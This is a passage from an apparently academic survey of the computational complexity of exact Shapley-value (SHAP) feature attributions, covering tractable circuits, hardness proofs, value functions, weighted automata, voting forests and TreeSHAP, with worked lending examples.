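where $S$ ranges over the coalitions of $\ell$ features below $g$. There may be exponentially many coalitions, but the list for each gate has only $m+1$ numbers, and the algorithm computes it from the lists of the gate's inputs. It first splits any AND or OR gate with more than two inputs into a chain of two-input gates. In the rules below, $p_y$ is the probability that feature $y$ equals 1, and $x_y$ is its value in the instance.

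| Gate $g$ | Rule | Property it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $a$ | $\alpha_g^0 = a$ | None |
| Feature $y$ | $\alpha_g^0 = p_y$ and $\alpha_g^1 = x_y$ | None |
| NOT $g_1$ | $\alpha_g^\ell = \binom{m}{\ell} - \alpha_{g_1}^\ell$ | None |
| $g_1$ OR $g_2$, with the same features below both | $\alpha_g^\ell = \alpha_{g_1}^\ell + \alpha_{g_2}^\ell$ | Determinism |
| $g_1$ AND $g_2$ | $\alpha_g^\ell = \sum_{i+j=\ell} \alpha_{g_1}^i\, \alpha_{g_2}^j$ | Decomposability |

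A NOT gate turns each expected value $E$ into $1-E$. Summing over the $\binom{m}{\ell}$ coalitions of size $\ell$ therefore gives $\binom{m}{\ell}$ minus the sum of the original expected values.

The two inputs of a deterministic OR gate are never both 1, so the gate's output equals their sum. For every coalition, the expected value of the output is therefore the sum of the expected values of the inputs. Without determinism, this sum would double-count the cases where both inputs are 1.

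The two sides of a decomposable AND gate share no features, so every coalition of size $\ell$ splits in exactly one way into $i$ features from the left and $j$ from the right. Because the features are also independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Summing over all $i$ and $j$ with $i + j = \ell$ gives the convolution in the table, the same operation used to multiply two polynomials.

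The rule for OR gates also requires the same features to appear below both inputs, a property called smoothness. We can enforce smoothness by attaching an always-true formula, such as ($y$ OR NOT $y$), to whichever input lacks $y$, but this can enlarge the circuit by a factor of $n$, the number of features. The optimised version of the algorithm avoids adding gates. An always-true gate over $d$ features has the list $\binom{d}{0}, \binom{d}{1}, \dots, \binom{d}{d}$, so the algorithm convolves the shorter list with these binomial coefficients before adding the two lists.

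### From the lists to a Shapley value

To score feature $i$, the algorithm computes the lists twice, once with the feature fixed to 1 and once with it fixed to 0. In both passes, coalitions contain only the other features. Let $\gamma^k$ and $\delta^k$ be the resulting numbers at the output gate. As in the oracle-based proof, a missing feature mixes the two cases, with weights $p_i$ and $1-p_i$. Making it known changes the total over coalitions of size $k$ by $(x_i - p_i)(\gamma^k - \delta^k)$, and therefore

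$$\phi_i = (x_i - p_i)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,(\gamma^k - \delta^k).$$

For the conference paper with values 1, 0, 1, 1 and the uniform distribution, the lists for scoring "new framework" are:

| Gate | Framework fixed to 1 | Framework fixed to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| guidelines | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| theory | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| applications | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| framework | 1 | 0 |
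| NOT theory | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| framework AND applications | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| NOT theory AND framework AND applications | 1/4, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| the OR gate | 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| the output gate | 3/8, 3/2, 2, 1 | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 0 |

The OR gate is not smooth, because its left side, theory, does not contain the variable applications. Convolving the left side's list (1/2, 0) with the coefficients (1, 1) extends it to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Adding the right side's list (1/4, 1, 1) then gives (3/4, 3/2, 1). At the output gate, the AND rule combines this list with the one for guidelines, (1/2, 1). For example, the entry for coalitions of size 1 is 1/2 × 3/2 + 1 × 3/4 = 3/2.

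The two lists at the output gate differ by 1/8, 3/4, 3/2 and 1. The weights for coalitions of size 0 to 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, and the factor in front is 1 − 1/2. The score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac14\cdot\frac18 + \frac1{12}\cdot\frac34 + \frac1{12}\cdot\frac32 + \frac14\cdot 1\right) = \frac{15}{64}.$$

For theory, the same procedure gives differences of 3/8, 5/4, 1 and 0. Their weighted sum is 9/32, which is positive because a deep result can only help a paper. The instance has a 0 for theory, so the sum is multiplied by 0 − 1/2, which gives a score of −9/64.

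Each gate has at most $n$ numbers in its list, and each number is a sum of at most about $n$ products. The running time for one feature is therefore $O(|C| \cdot n^2)$, where $|C|$ is the number of connections in the circuit, and scoring all features separately takes $n$ times as long. This bound counts each arithmetic operation as one step. The fractions get longer as the algorithm moves up the circuit, but the total time stays polynomial.

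The algorithm needs only small changes to handle features with more than two values. The inputs to the circuit become tests such as "colour = red". The list for this test contains the probability of red, followed by 1 if the instance is red and 0 otherwise. When the feature being scored is missing, the mixture includes all its values instead of two. These changes cover decision trees and diagrams with any finite number of values per feature. Arenas and colleagues leave continuous features to future work.

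### Why the circuit needs both properties

Without either one of the two properties, the problem becomes #P-hard, even under the uniform distribution. The proof uses De Morgan's laws. Since

A AND B = NOT (NOT A OR NOT B),

we can remove every AND gate from any circuit in linear time. The new circuit is decomposable for the trivial reason that it has no AND gates left. Applying the dual law,

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B),

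removes every OR gate and leaves a circuit that is trivially deterministic. So every Boolean circuit has an equivalent of about the same size with either property we choose. Counting the accepted inputs of an arbitrary circuit is #P-hard, and by the counting identity, computing Shapley values is too.

Counting is also hard for ordinary formulas, so the hardness doesn't come from the unusual use of NOT gates. In an OR of ANDs, each AND joins conditions on different features once we remove repetitions and contradictions, so the formula is decomposable. It usually isn't deterministic, and counting its satisfying assignments is #P-hard. In an AND of ORs, we can make each clause deterministic by rewriting $x_1$ OR $x_2$ as $x_1$ OR (NOT $x_1$ AND $x_2$). The clauses still share features, so the formula isn't decomposable, and counting is again #P-hard.

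### Compiling a neural network

A model that isn't a tractable circuit can sometimes be converted into one. Knowledge compilation is the study of such conversions. A conversion can be slow, but each model needs only one, and the resulting circuit can be used to explain any number of predictions.

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, tried this on a binary neural network, whose weights, inputs and neuron outputs each take one of two values. They trained it to predict whether house prices in a Californian census block were above or below average. The network had 13 binary features, one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron.

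With weights of 1 and −1, a neuron is true exactly when enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights. For example, a neuron with weights −1, −1 and 1 and a constant term of 0.16 is true when at least two of the conditions $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = -1$ and $x_3 = 1$ hold. Bertossi and León write such a neuron as a formula by building up the statement "at least $t$ of the first $k$ inputs match" one input at a time. The statement holds if at least $t$ of the first $k-1$ inputs match, or if input $k$ matches and at least $t-1$ of the earlier ones do too.

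They substitute the formulas for one layer into those for the next, until they have a single CNF formula for the whole network. They then convert the CNF into a sentential decision diagram, a generalisation of an OBDD, and read the circuit off the diagram in linear time.

| Stage | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Network to CNF | 2,391 clauses | 1.3 hours |
| CNF to circuit | 18,671 nodes | 0.83 seconds |
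| Shapley values for 100 instances, using the circuit | 13 scores each | 4.2 minutes |
| The same values, querying the network as a black box | 13 scores each | 7.7 hours |

Both methods gave identical scores. Even counting the conversion, the circuit took less time for 100 instances than the black-box method took for 20.

The comparison overstates the circuit's advantage, however. Thirteen binary features allow only 8,192 inputs, fewer than the circuit has nodes, so a complete table of the network's outputs would have been smaller than the circuit. Applying the definition to such a table means summing about 1.6 million terms ($3^{13}$) per instance, which an efficient program can do in well under a second. The black-box method took over four minutes per instance, so it was slow more because of its implementation than because of the problem's size. The experiment shows that compilation works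 on a trained network, but not that it works on networks too large to tabulate.

Both steps of the conversion can take exponential time. The formulas grow from layer to layer, and in the worst case the CNF is exponentially larger than the network. The usual remedy is to add variables for intermediate results, but Bertossi and León couldn't do this because the extra variables would count as features in the Shapley computation, and eliminating them afterwards could destroy determinism. They instead simplified the formulas with a SAT solver, which slowed the growth but made building the CNF the most computationally demanding step in practice.

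The second step takes time exponential only in the treewidth of the CNF, which helps when each feature shares clauses with only a few others. Here the treewidth was 12, the maximum for 13 variables, so every pair of features appeared together in some clause. This is unsurprising because every hidden neuron received every feature. A similarly dense network with 100 features could have a treewidth near 99, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

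Better compilers can't remove this obstacle in general. Shapley values take polynomial time to compute once we have the circuit, so if computing them is #P-hard for a class of models, compiling some of those models must take more than polynomial time, under the usual complexity assumptions. Bertossi lists random forests among the models that compile efficiently, but this can't hold in general for forests that vote, because Marzouk and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values for these forests is #P-hard even with independent features. Arenas and colleagues also name random forests as a candidate for compilation, but warn that the conversion can require a lot of computation.

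## How the treatment of missing features changes the difficulty

The circuit algorithm multiplies probabilities at AND gates, which works only if the features are independent. Features in real data usually depend on one another. For example, people with high incomes are more likely to own their homes. With dependent features, there is more than one reasonable way to fill in the missing ones, and for some models this choice determines whether Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

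### Three value functions

Let $x$ be the instance, $S$ a coalition and $\bar S$ the set of missing features. Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for the input that takes its values from $x$ on $S$ and from $z$ everywhere else. The three common value functions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[\,f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\,]$$

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[\,f(x_S; z_{\bar S})\,]$$

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S; r_{\bar S})$$

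where $z$ is a random input and $r$ is a fixed reference input. Conditional SHAP uses the same conditional expectation as the conference example. Interventional SHAP draws a whole input at random and then overwrites the features in $S$ with the instance's values, so the known features have no influence on the missing ones. Baseline SHAP needs no distribution at all.

Suppose a lender has records of six applicants, each with two features. The counts come from a small dataset that Van den Broeck and colleagues use for another purpose.

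| High income | Homeowner | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The lender's classifier approves every applicant with a high income and ignores home ownership. The instance is an applicant with a high income and a home, and the reference input for baseline SHAP is an applicant with neither.

| | Conditional | Interventional | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
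| Value with nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Value with income known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with home ownership known | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for income** | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Score for home ownership** | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional and interventional scores differ because of the third row. Two of the three homeowners have high incomes, so conditioning on home ownership raises the expectation to 2/3. Conditional SHAP therefore gives credit to home ownership, which the classifier never uses. Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it can evaluate the model on combinations of values that don't occur in the data. Baseline SHAP gives income a higher score because the reference applicant has a low income, so the value is 0 instead of 1/2 whenever income is missing.

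If the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so the conditional and interventional values coincide. The earlier results for independent features therefore apply to both. Baseline SHAP is the special case of interventional SHAP in which the random input always equals $r$. Interventional SHAP on a dataset is the average of the baseline scores with each row as the reference input. In the example, income has a baseline score of 1 when the reference is one of the three applicants with low incomes and 0 when it is one of the other three, for an average of 1/2.

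Marzouk and colleagues point out that popular software, including KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically computes interventional values. Most early complexity results, however, concerned conditional values.

### Naive Bayes and a model that returns one feature

A naive Bayes distribution is one of the simplest distributions that allow features to depend on each other. It has one central feature, $X_0$, and the other features are independent of one another once we know $X_0$. For example, $X_0$ might be a disease and the other features its symptoms.

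Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, under naive Bayes distributions, deciding whether a conditional SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, even for a model that just returns the value of $X_0$. The value of any single coalition is easy to compute with Bayes' rule, so the difficulty must come from averaging over coalitions, as it did for weighted majority games.

In the proof, every feature of the instance equals 1. When $X_0$ joins a coalition, the value rises to 1, because the model's output is then certain. The score of $X_0$ is therefore 1 minus a weighted average, over all coalitions $S$ of the other features, of the probability that $X_0 = 1$ given that the features in $S$ equal 1. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

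$$\Pr(X_0 = 1 \mid X_S = 1) = \sigma\Big(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $b_0$ is the logarithm of the prior odds of $X_0 = 1$, and $b_i$ is the logarithm of the factor by which feature $i$ changes those odds. This is a logistic regression whose inputs record which features belong to the coalition.

The rest of the proof follows the number partitioning argument for logistic regression. Given numbers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ with total $2c$, we choose the probabilities so that $b_i = mk_i$ and $b_0 = -mc - m/2$ for some large $m$. The predicted probability is close to 1 for coalitions whose numbers total more than $c$, and close to 0 for all others. A coalition and its complement have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so we can pair them as before. The score is close to 1/2 if no coalition totals exactly $c$, and noticeably higher if one does.

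The score is close to 7/12 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which can be split into two groups with equal sums, and close to 1/2 for 1, 1 and 4, which can't. Comparing the score with a suitable threshold therefore solves the partitioning problem.

The model in the proof is so simple that restricting the problem to simpler models doesn't make it easier. The result covers every class that contains a model depending only on $X_0$, including linear regression and decision trees. It also covers every family of distributions that can represent naive Bayes, such as Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth.

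### Datasets and positive formulas

In practice, the distribution is often the empirical distribution, which gives every row of a dataset equal weight. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing conditional SHAP scores under this distribution is #P-hard, even though computing the expected output of any model takes only one pass over the data. The conditional value of a coalition also takes one pass, since it is the average output over the rows that match the instance on that coalition. The problem is hard even though a dataset of $m$ rows has at most $m$ distinct outcomes, whereas a product distribution over $n$ binary features can have $2^n$.

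The difficulty again comes from averaging over the coalitions. Each coalition matches a set of rows, and there can be exponentially many different sets. The proof relates these sets to the satisfying assignments of a positive partitioned 2CNF formula, which is an AND of clauses of the form $U_i$ OR $V_j$, where the $U$ and $V$ variables are two separate groups and none are negated.

Here the formula has a variable $U_i$ for each row and a variable $V_j$ for each feature. It contains the clause $U_i$ OR $V_j$ whenever row $i$ differs from the instance on feature $j$. Given an assignment, let the coalition $S$ consist of the features whose variables are false, and let $T$ consist of the rows whose variables are false. A clause fails only if both its variables are false. The assignment therefore satisfies the formula exactly when every row in $T$ matches the instance on every feature in $S$.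 If $r(S)$ rows match the coalition $S$, there are $2^{r(S)}$ possible choices of $T$, so the number of satisfying assignments is

$$\sum_S 2^{r(S)}.$$

In the lending example, all six applicants match the empty coalition, three match on income, three match on home ownership and two match on both. The formula has 64 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 84 satisfying assignments.

Scott Provan and Michael Ball showed in 1983 that counting these assignments is #P-hard in general. Each conditional value is an average over $r(S)$ rows, so the same numbers $r(S)$ appear as denominators. The proof recovers the count from Shapley values computed on several enlarged datasets. Adding $t$ copies of the instance changes every $r(S)$ to $r(S) + t$, and adding columns changes the weights of the coalition sizes. Solving the resulting linear equations gives the number of coalitions of each size that match each number of rows,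 which is enough to compute the sum above.

As with naive Bayes, the hardness holds even for models that depend on a single feature, but it requires many rows. With 15 rows, there are at most 32,768 possible selections of rows, and we can group the coalitions by the rows they select.

If the instance isn't in the dataset, some coalitions match no row, and the conditional expectation is undefined. Van den Broeck and colleagues set it to 0 by convention. The full coalition then has value 0 whatever the model predicts, so the scores no longer sum to the prediction minus the expected output.

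### Automata for interventional and baseline SHAP

Marzouk and colleagues showed that interventional and baseline SHAP can be computed in polynomial time in many settings where conditional SHAP is hard. Their proof treats an input as a string of feature values and uses weighted automata, which compute numbers by multiplying matrices. A weighted automaton has a start vector $\alpha$, an end vector $\beta$ and a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$. Its output on the string $w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$ is

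$$f(w) = \alpha^T A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_n}\, \beta.$$

Decision trees, linear regression and ensembles that average the outputs of trees can be converted into weighted automata in polynomial time. For a tree, we can build a small automaton for each leaf that outputs the leaf's value if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise, and add these automata together.

The distribution comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and at each step emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the current state. The probability of a string is again a product of matrices, so an automaton can compute it. If we let the probabilities vary with the position in the string, hidden Markov models can represent product distributions, naive Bayes distributions and datasets. For a dataset, for example, we can use one hidden state per row, chosen at the start and never changed.

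A coalition becomes a pattern, which is the instance with the symbol # in place of each missing value. For the instance 0011, the coalition of the first and third features is 0#1#. To compute the score of feature $i$, Marzouk and colleagues combine automata for four functions:

- the model's output $f(u)$ on a string $u$
- the probability $D(z)$ of a random string $z$
- a test $T(p, z, u)$, which is 1 if filling the gaps in pattern $p$ with the symbols of $z$ gives $u$, and 0 otherwise
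- the weight $A(p)$ of the pattern in the Shapley formula, which depends on the number of gaps.

The test automaton reads three strings in parallel, one symbol of each at a time. A second version of it, $T_i$, fills feature $i$ from the instance instead of from $z$. The score is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_p A(p) \sum_z D(z) \sum_u f(u)\,\big(T_i(p,z,u) - T(p,z,u)\big).$$

Each sum has exponentially many terms, but two operations on automata let us compute it without listing them. The first, the product, combines two automata into a third whose output is the product of theirs, using the Kronecker product of their matrices. If the originals have 5 and 10 states, the new one has 50.

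The second operation, projection, takes such a product and sums it over all possible values of one string. For matrices $M_\sigma$ that are the same at every position, the distributive law gives

$$\sum_{w} M_{w_1} M_{w_2} \cdots M_{w_n} = \Big(\sum_\sigma M_\sigma\Big)^n.$$

With two symbols, the left-hand side has $2^n$ terms, while the right-hand side takes one addition and $n-1$ multiplications. If the matrices vary by position, we add them separately at each position and multiply the results.

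Three projections give the score. The first removes $u$ and leaves the change in the model's output for each pattern $p$ and random string $z$. The second removes $z$ and leaves the expected change for each pattern. The third removes $p$ by adding up the weighted changes. The same steps work for baseline SHAP if the distribution always produces the reference input.

The method doesn't work for conditional SHAP, because computing a conditional expectation requires dividing by the probability that a random input matches the explained input on the coalition's features. This probability differs between coalitions. Automata can compute the numerator and the denominator separately, but the distributive law doesn't simplify a sum of such ratios. In the naive Bayes proof, the same division produced the logistic function.

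The method runs in polynomial time but can be slow. If we multiply out the sizes and running times that Marzouk and colleagues give, the bound for the last projection grows with the ninth power of the number of features and with the square of the sizes of both the model's automaton and the hidden Markov model. They leave optimisation to future work. Specialised algorithms are much faster for trees when the data comes from a dataset.

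In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (NeurIPS 2025), Marzouk, Bassan and Katz extend the approach to tensor networks, which represent large arrays of numbers as combinations of smaller ones. A chain of matrices like the one in a weighted automaton is a simple tensor network called a tensor train. They show that parallel computation can find exact Shapley values for tensor trains in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input size. Because matrix multiplication is associative, processors can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, halving the length of the chain in each round. For binarised neural networks, the kind that Bertossi and León compiled into circuits, they show that computing Shapley values is tractable when the width is fixed but remains hard when only the depth is fixed.

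### Results by model and value function

The table combines the results of Marzouk and colleagues with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues, and gives the stronger result where both cover a case. In particular, Marzouk and colleagues list conditional SHAP on datasets as NP-hard, but the earlier theorem shows it is #P-hard.

| Model | Baseline | Conditional or interventional, independent features | Interventional, dependent features | Conditional, dependent features |
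|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, averaging ensembles, linear regression, weighted automata | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Voting ensembles of trees | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard on datasets, #P-hard under hidden Markov models | #P-hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | Not polynomial unless P = NP | #P-hard | Not polynomial on datasets unless P = NP, #P-hard under hidden Markov models | #P-hard |
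| Recurrent networks with ReLU activations | coNP-hard | NP-hard | coNP-hard on datasets, NP-hard under hidden Markov models | NP-hard under hidden Markov models |

"Dependent features" here means a dataset or a hidden Markov model. The choice of value function changes the problem from polynomial to hard only in the first row of the table. For the models in the other rows, even baseline SHAP is hard, although it needs only one model evaluation per coalition.

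Interventional SHAP is at least as hard to compute as baseline SHAP, because the two value functions are the same when the dataset's only row is the reference input.

### Averaging and voting

Van den Broeck and colleagues originally listed random forests among the models with polynomial-time Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva point out in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* that the argument for this assumes a forest that outputs a sum or an average, so it doesn't cover forests that classify by voting.

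Computing scores for forests that use majority voting is #P-hard, even under the uniform distribution. The proof turns a CNF formula with $t$ clauses into a forest with one tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The forest also has $t-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2t-1$ votes is at least $t$, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when every clause is satisfied. Counting the inputs it accepts is therefore the same as counting the formula's satisfying assignments. The result extends to boosted trees and weighted voting, since both can simulate a majority vote.

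Marzouk and colleagues use a similar forest to show that baseline SHAP is NP-hard for voting ensembles. They reduce from 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for CNF formulas with three literals per clause. They add a feature $x_{n+1}$ to the formula's $n$ variables, and each clause tree now votes 1 only if its clause is satisfied and $x_{n+1} = 1$. The instance is all ones and the reference input is all zeros, so each coalition of the first $n$ features corresponds to the truth assignment that sets the variables in the coalition to 1 and the rest to 0.

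When $x_{n+1}$ joins a coalition, the forest's output changes from 0 to 1 if the coalition's assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise stays at 0. The score of $x_{n+1}$ is therefore positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same construction works for shorter clauses. For example, the formula ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) needs three trees, one of which always votes 0. Of its five satisfying assignments, one has a single true variable, three have two and one has three, so the score of $x_4$ is 1/12 + 3/12 + 1/4 = 7/12.

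These results are for scores that explain the predicted class. If we instead explain the sum of the trees' outputs before the vote or threshold, the ensemble counts as an averaging ensemble, so interventional and baseline SHAP take polynomial time. As with the log-odds in logistic regression, these scores are easier to compute because they explain a different output.

### Dummy players and neural networks

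For neural networks, the proof that baseline SHAP is hard starts from weighted majority games, where a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota. A dummy is a player who never changes the result. If three players have 2, 2 and 1 votes and the quota is 4, the third player is a dummy, because a coalition wins exactly when it includes the first two. Lowering the quota to 3 gives the third player influence. Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single coalition in which the player changes the result is a short proof that the player is not a dummy.

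Marzouk and colleagues build a network that imitates such a game, and choose an instance and a reference input so that $v_{\text{base}}(S)$ reproduces the value of each coalition. Adding votes never turns a win into a loss, so no player's contribution is negative. Dummies therefore score zero, and all other players score above zero. Recurrent networks with ReLU activations can reproduce the game exactly. Sigmoid networks can only approximate the jump from losing to winning, so the proof compares the score with a small positive threshold instead of zero.

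### Restricting the orders

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues introduced in 2019, keep the conditional value function but average only over the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. These orders are determined by a causal graph, in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the second depends on the first. The scores still sum to the prediction minus the expected output, because this is true in every order, but interchangeable features can now get different scores.

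In the lending example, if income influences home ownership, the only admissible order puts income first. Income then scores 1/2 and home ownership scores 0. If home ownership influences income instead, home ownership comes first and scores 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and income scores 1/3. The data and the classifier are the same in both cases, so an error in the causal graph can make the scores wrong.

*Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that restricting the orders can also make the computation easier. Under naive Bayes distributions, with the network as the causal graph, asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time for exactly the model classes, including decision trees, for which ordinary Shapley values can be too under product distributions.

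The reason is that $X_0$ must now come first in every order. Its score is just the expected output given $X_0$ minus the expected output with nothing known. Once $X_0$ is known, the other features are independent, and computing their scores is an ordinary Shapley problem under a product distribution. For the model that returns $X_0$, whose ordinary score was NP-hard to compute, the asymmetric score of $X_0$ takes a single subtraction and every other feature scores 0. (Companeetz and colleagues describe the ordinary problem as #P-hard, but the theorem they cite establishes NP-hardness.)

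When the causal graph is a rooted tree, the algorithm groups the admissible orders by which features come before the one being scored. That feature's ancestors always come before it and its descendants always come after, so the groups differ only in the remaining features. A tree with $l$ leaves and depth $h$ has at most $h^l + 1$ groups, and the algorithm finds them all, with the number of orders in each, in time polynomial in the number of groups. This works well for trees with few branches, but if the root has 50 children, any subset of the other 49 can precede a given child, which makes $2^{49}$ groups. The theorem does not need this grouping when the distribution is naive Bayes.

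## Exact Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles

TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for trees, is much faster than the automata-based method of Marzouk and colleagues because it processes each leaf separately, using only the features on the path to that leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced a path-dependent version, which fills in missing features using the number of training rows that took each branch. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) added an interventional version, which uses a background dataset instead.

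A small regression tree sets credit limits, in thousands of dollars, for the six applicants in the lending example. It tests income first and gives applicants with low incomes a limit of 0. For the others, it tests home ownership and sets a limit of 12 for homeowners and 6 for non-homeowners. The instance is again an applicant with a high income and a home, so the prediction is 12. The average prediction over the six applicants is 5.

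### The path-dependent version

The value of a coalition is the sum of the tree's leaf values, each multiplied by the weight that reaches that leaf. One unit of weight enters at the root. If a node tests a feature in the coalition, all the weight at that node follows the instance's branch. Otherwise, the weight splits in proportion to the number of training rows that took each branch.

Suppose the path to a leaf tests $d$ different features. For each such feature $j$, let $o_j$ be 1 if the instance passes every test of $j$ on the path, and 0 otherwise. Let $z_j$ be the fraction of the weight that stays on the path when $j$ is missing. A coalition $S$ then sends the leaf a weight of

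$$\prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j.$$

The Shapley formula needs the total of these weights for each coalition size, and we can find all the totals at once by multiplying out the polynomial

$$\prod_{j} (z_j + o_j t).$$

The coefficient of $t^k$ is the total weight from all coalitions of $k$ features. Multiplying $d$ short factors takes about $d^2$ steps, whereas listing the coalitions takes $2^d$. Features not on the path never change the weight at this leaf, so leaving them out does not affect the other scores.

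To score feature $i$, we remove its factor from the product. If the remaining polynomial has coefficients $c_0, \dots, c_{d-1}$, a leaf with value $w$ adds the following amount to the score:

$$w\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\, c_k$$

In the example, half of the applicants have high incomes, and two thirds of those own homes. Both Shapley weights are 1/2 when $d = 2$.

| Leaf | Value | Income factor | Home factor | Added to income | Added to home ownership |
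|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 1/2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| High income, no home | 6 | 1/2 + $t$ | 1/3 | 6 × ½ × ½ × ⅓ = 1/2 | 6 × (−⅓) × ½ × (½ + 1) = −3/2 |
| High income, home | 12 | 1/2 + $t$ | 2/3 + $t$ | 12 × ½ × ½ × (⅔ + 1) = 5 | 12 × ⅓ × ½ × (½ + 1) = 3 |
| **Score** | | | | **11/2** | **3/2** |

The scores sum to 7, which is the prediction of 12 minus the average of 5.

Lundberg and colleagues use a table instead of a polynomial, with one entry per coalition size that already includes the Shapley weights. As the algorithm moves down the tree, a step called EXTEND adds each feature to the table. A second step, UNWIND, removes a feature when a path tests it again. The algorithm also uses UNWIND at each leaf, where it removes every feature in turn to compute that feature's score.

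Each step takes time proportional to the depth $D$, and each leaf needs up to $D$ steps. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, explaining one instance therefore takes $O(TLD^2)$ time, compared with $O(TL2^n)$ for a direct sum over coalitions of $n$ features. In the 2018 experiments, explaining a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

### The interventional version

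The interventional version computes baseline scores with one background row at a time as the reference input, and then averages them. With a single reference input, each coalition reaches exactly one leaf. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give four rules for deciding which coalitions reach a given leaf. At each test on the path:

| Instance passes | Background row passes | Condition for staying on the path |
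|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The feature must be known |
| No | Yes | The feature must be missing |
| Yes | Yes | None |
| No | No | No coalition can stay on the path |

If the leaf is reachable, the rules produce a set of $p$ features that must be known and a set of $q$ features that must be missing. As features become known one at a time, a feature from the first set brings the prediction to this leaf only if it becomes known after the rest of its set and before every feature in the second set. This happens in a fraction $(p-1)!\,q!/(p+q)!$ of the orders, so the feature's score rises by the leaf value times this fraction. By the same argument, the score of each feature in the second set falls by $p!\,(q-1)!/(p+q)!$ times the leaf value, so neither change requires a polynomial to compute.

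Suppose the background row is an applicant with a low income and no home. The leaf with value 12 is reached only when both features are known, so each gains 6. The leaf with value 6 is reached only when income is known and home ownership is missing, so income gains 3 and home ownership loses 3. The scores for this row are 9 for income and 3 for home ownership. Averaging over all six applicants gives 5 for income and 2 for home ownership.

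Lundberg and colleagues give a running time of $O(TRL)$ for one instance, where $R$ is the number of background rows. This running time no longer has a factor of $D^2$, but it grows with the size of the background dataset.

### What the path-dependent version computes

Lundberg and colleagues presented the 2018 algorithm as an exact method for conditional SHAP. They described a leaf's weight as the fraction of coalition-matching training rows that fall into it. Users questioned this on GitHub, and Van den Broeck and colleagues published a counterexample.

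The counterexample uses the counts from the lending dataset and a tree that tests first income and then home ownership, with a leaf value $F(\text{income}, \text{home})$ for each combination. Suppose all we know is that the applicant has no home. Of the three such applicants, two have low incomes, so the conditional expectation is

$$\tfrac23 F(0,0) + \tfrac13 F(1,0).$$

The algorithm starts at the root, where income is missing, and splits the weight equally because half of all applicants have high incomes. It returns

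$$\tfrac12 F(0,0) + \tfrac12 F(1,0).$$

The error arises because home ownership is tested below income, so knowing it comes too late to change the split at the root. If the only known feature is income, the algorithm is correct on this tree, because the counts below the root come only from applicants with the relevant income. The credit tree shows both cases:

| Known features | Path-dependent | Conditional | Interventional |
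|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Income | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Home ownership | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Score for income** | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| **Score for home ownership** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The path-dependent scores are exact Shapley values of a fourth value function, which is defined by the traversal of the tree. If the features are independent in the training data, all three columns match. Otherwise, the path-dependent scores can depend on how the tree is arranged. For example, an equivalent tree that tests home ownership first would give the six applicants the same credit limits, but the scores would change from 5.5 and 1.5 to 4 and 3.

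Under the usual complexity assumptions, no correction can make the algorithm compute exact conditional values in polynomial time. Computing those values is #P-hard when a dataset defines the distribution, and Van den Broeck and colleagues show that a tree can store any dataset compactly. The tree tests the features in a fixed order and stores each distinct row's share of the data in its own leaf. Combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data end early in leaves with value 0. This tree is at most twice the size of the dataset, so the problem is also #P-hard when a tree defines the distribution.

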